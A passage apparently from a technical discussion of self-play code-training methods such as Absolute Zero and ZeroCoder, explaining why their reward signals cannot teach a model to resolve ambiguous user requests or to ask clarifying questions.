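Neither Absolute Zero nor ZeroCoder without labelled problems can teach a model whether a user who asks for the second-largest number wants duplicates counted. Absolute Zero has no user requests to interpret, and the reward in this form of ZeroCoder depends on which reading wins the selection, not on what the user meant.

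Trusted tests and reference solutions carry some information about intent, because they record what the people who wrote the training tasks wanted. A model trained on many such tasks could learn that programming-contest writers usually mean distinct values, and apply that to a new request. This helps to the extent that the new user follows the same conventions.

The five systems reward a model only for programs, tests, proposed tasks and answers to those tasks, not for pointing out that a description has two readings. A model that asked the user which reading was right would get no reward, and some of the systems would penalize it for answering in the wrong format.
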